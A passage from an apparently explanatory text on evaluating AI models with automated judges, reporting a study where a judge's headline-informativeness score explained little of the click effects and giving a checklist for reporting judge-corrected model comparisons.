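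Schultzberg also tried to predict the results of 183 headline experiments from a judge's scores for how informative each headline was. Changes in the score explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. Informativeness and clicks are different goals, so this result is weak evidence about judges in general, but it is a reason for a company to check that its score predicts the outcome it cares about.

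### A checklist for reporting a corrected comparison

This list draws on the reporting advice of Fiedler and Crayton. A report should state:

1. The gap it estimates, including the models, the prompts and whose ratings count.
2. The judge's exact version and prompt, and the dates of the scores and the human ratings.
3. How the evaluator chose the rated answers, how many came from each model, and whether the models share a calibration.
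4. The judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals. For a graded score, it should give the average rating at each score instead.
5. The raw gap, the gap from human ratings alone and the corrected gap, each with an interval that allows for the limited number of ratings and for shared prompts.
6. Any use of the judge's scores to train or select a model, and any use of the rated answers to tune the judge.
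7. If the models share a calibration, how much the judge would have to favour one of them to reverse the result. For the raw gap of 0.12 between A and B, it would have to overrate A by 12 points more than B.
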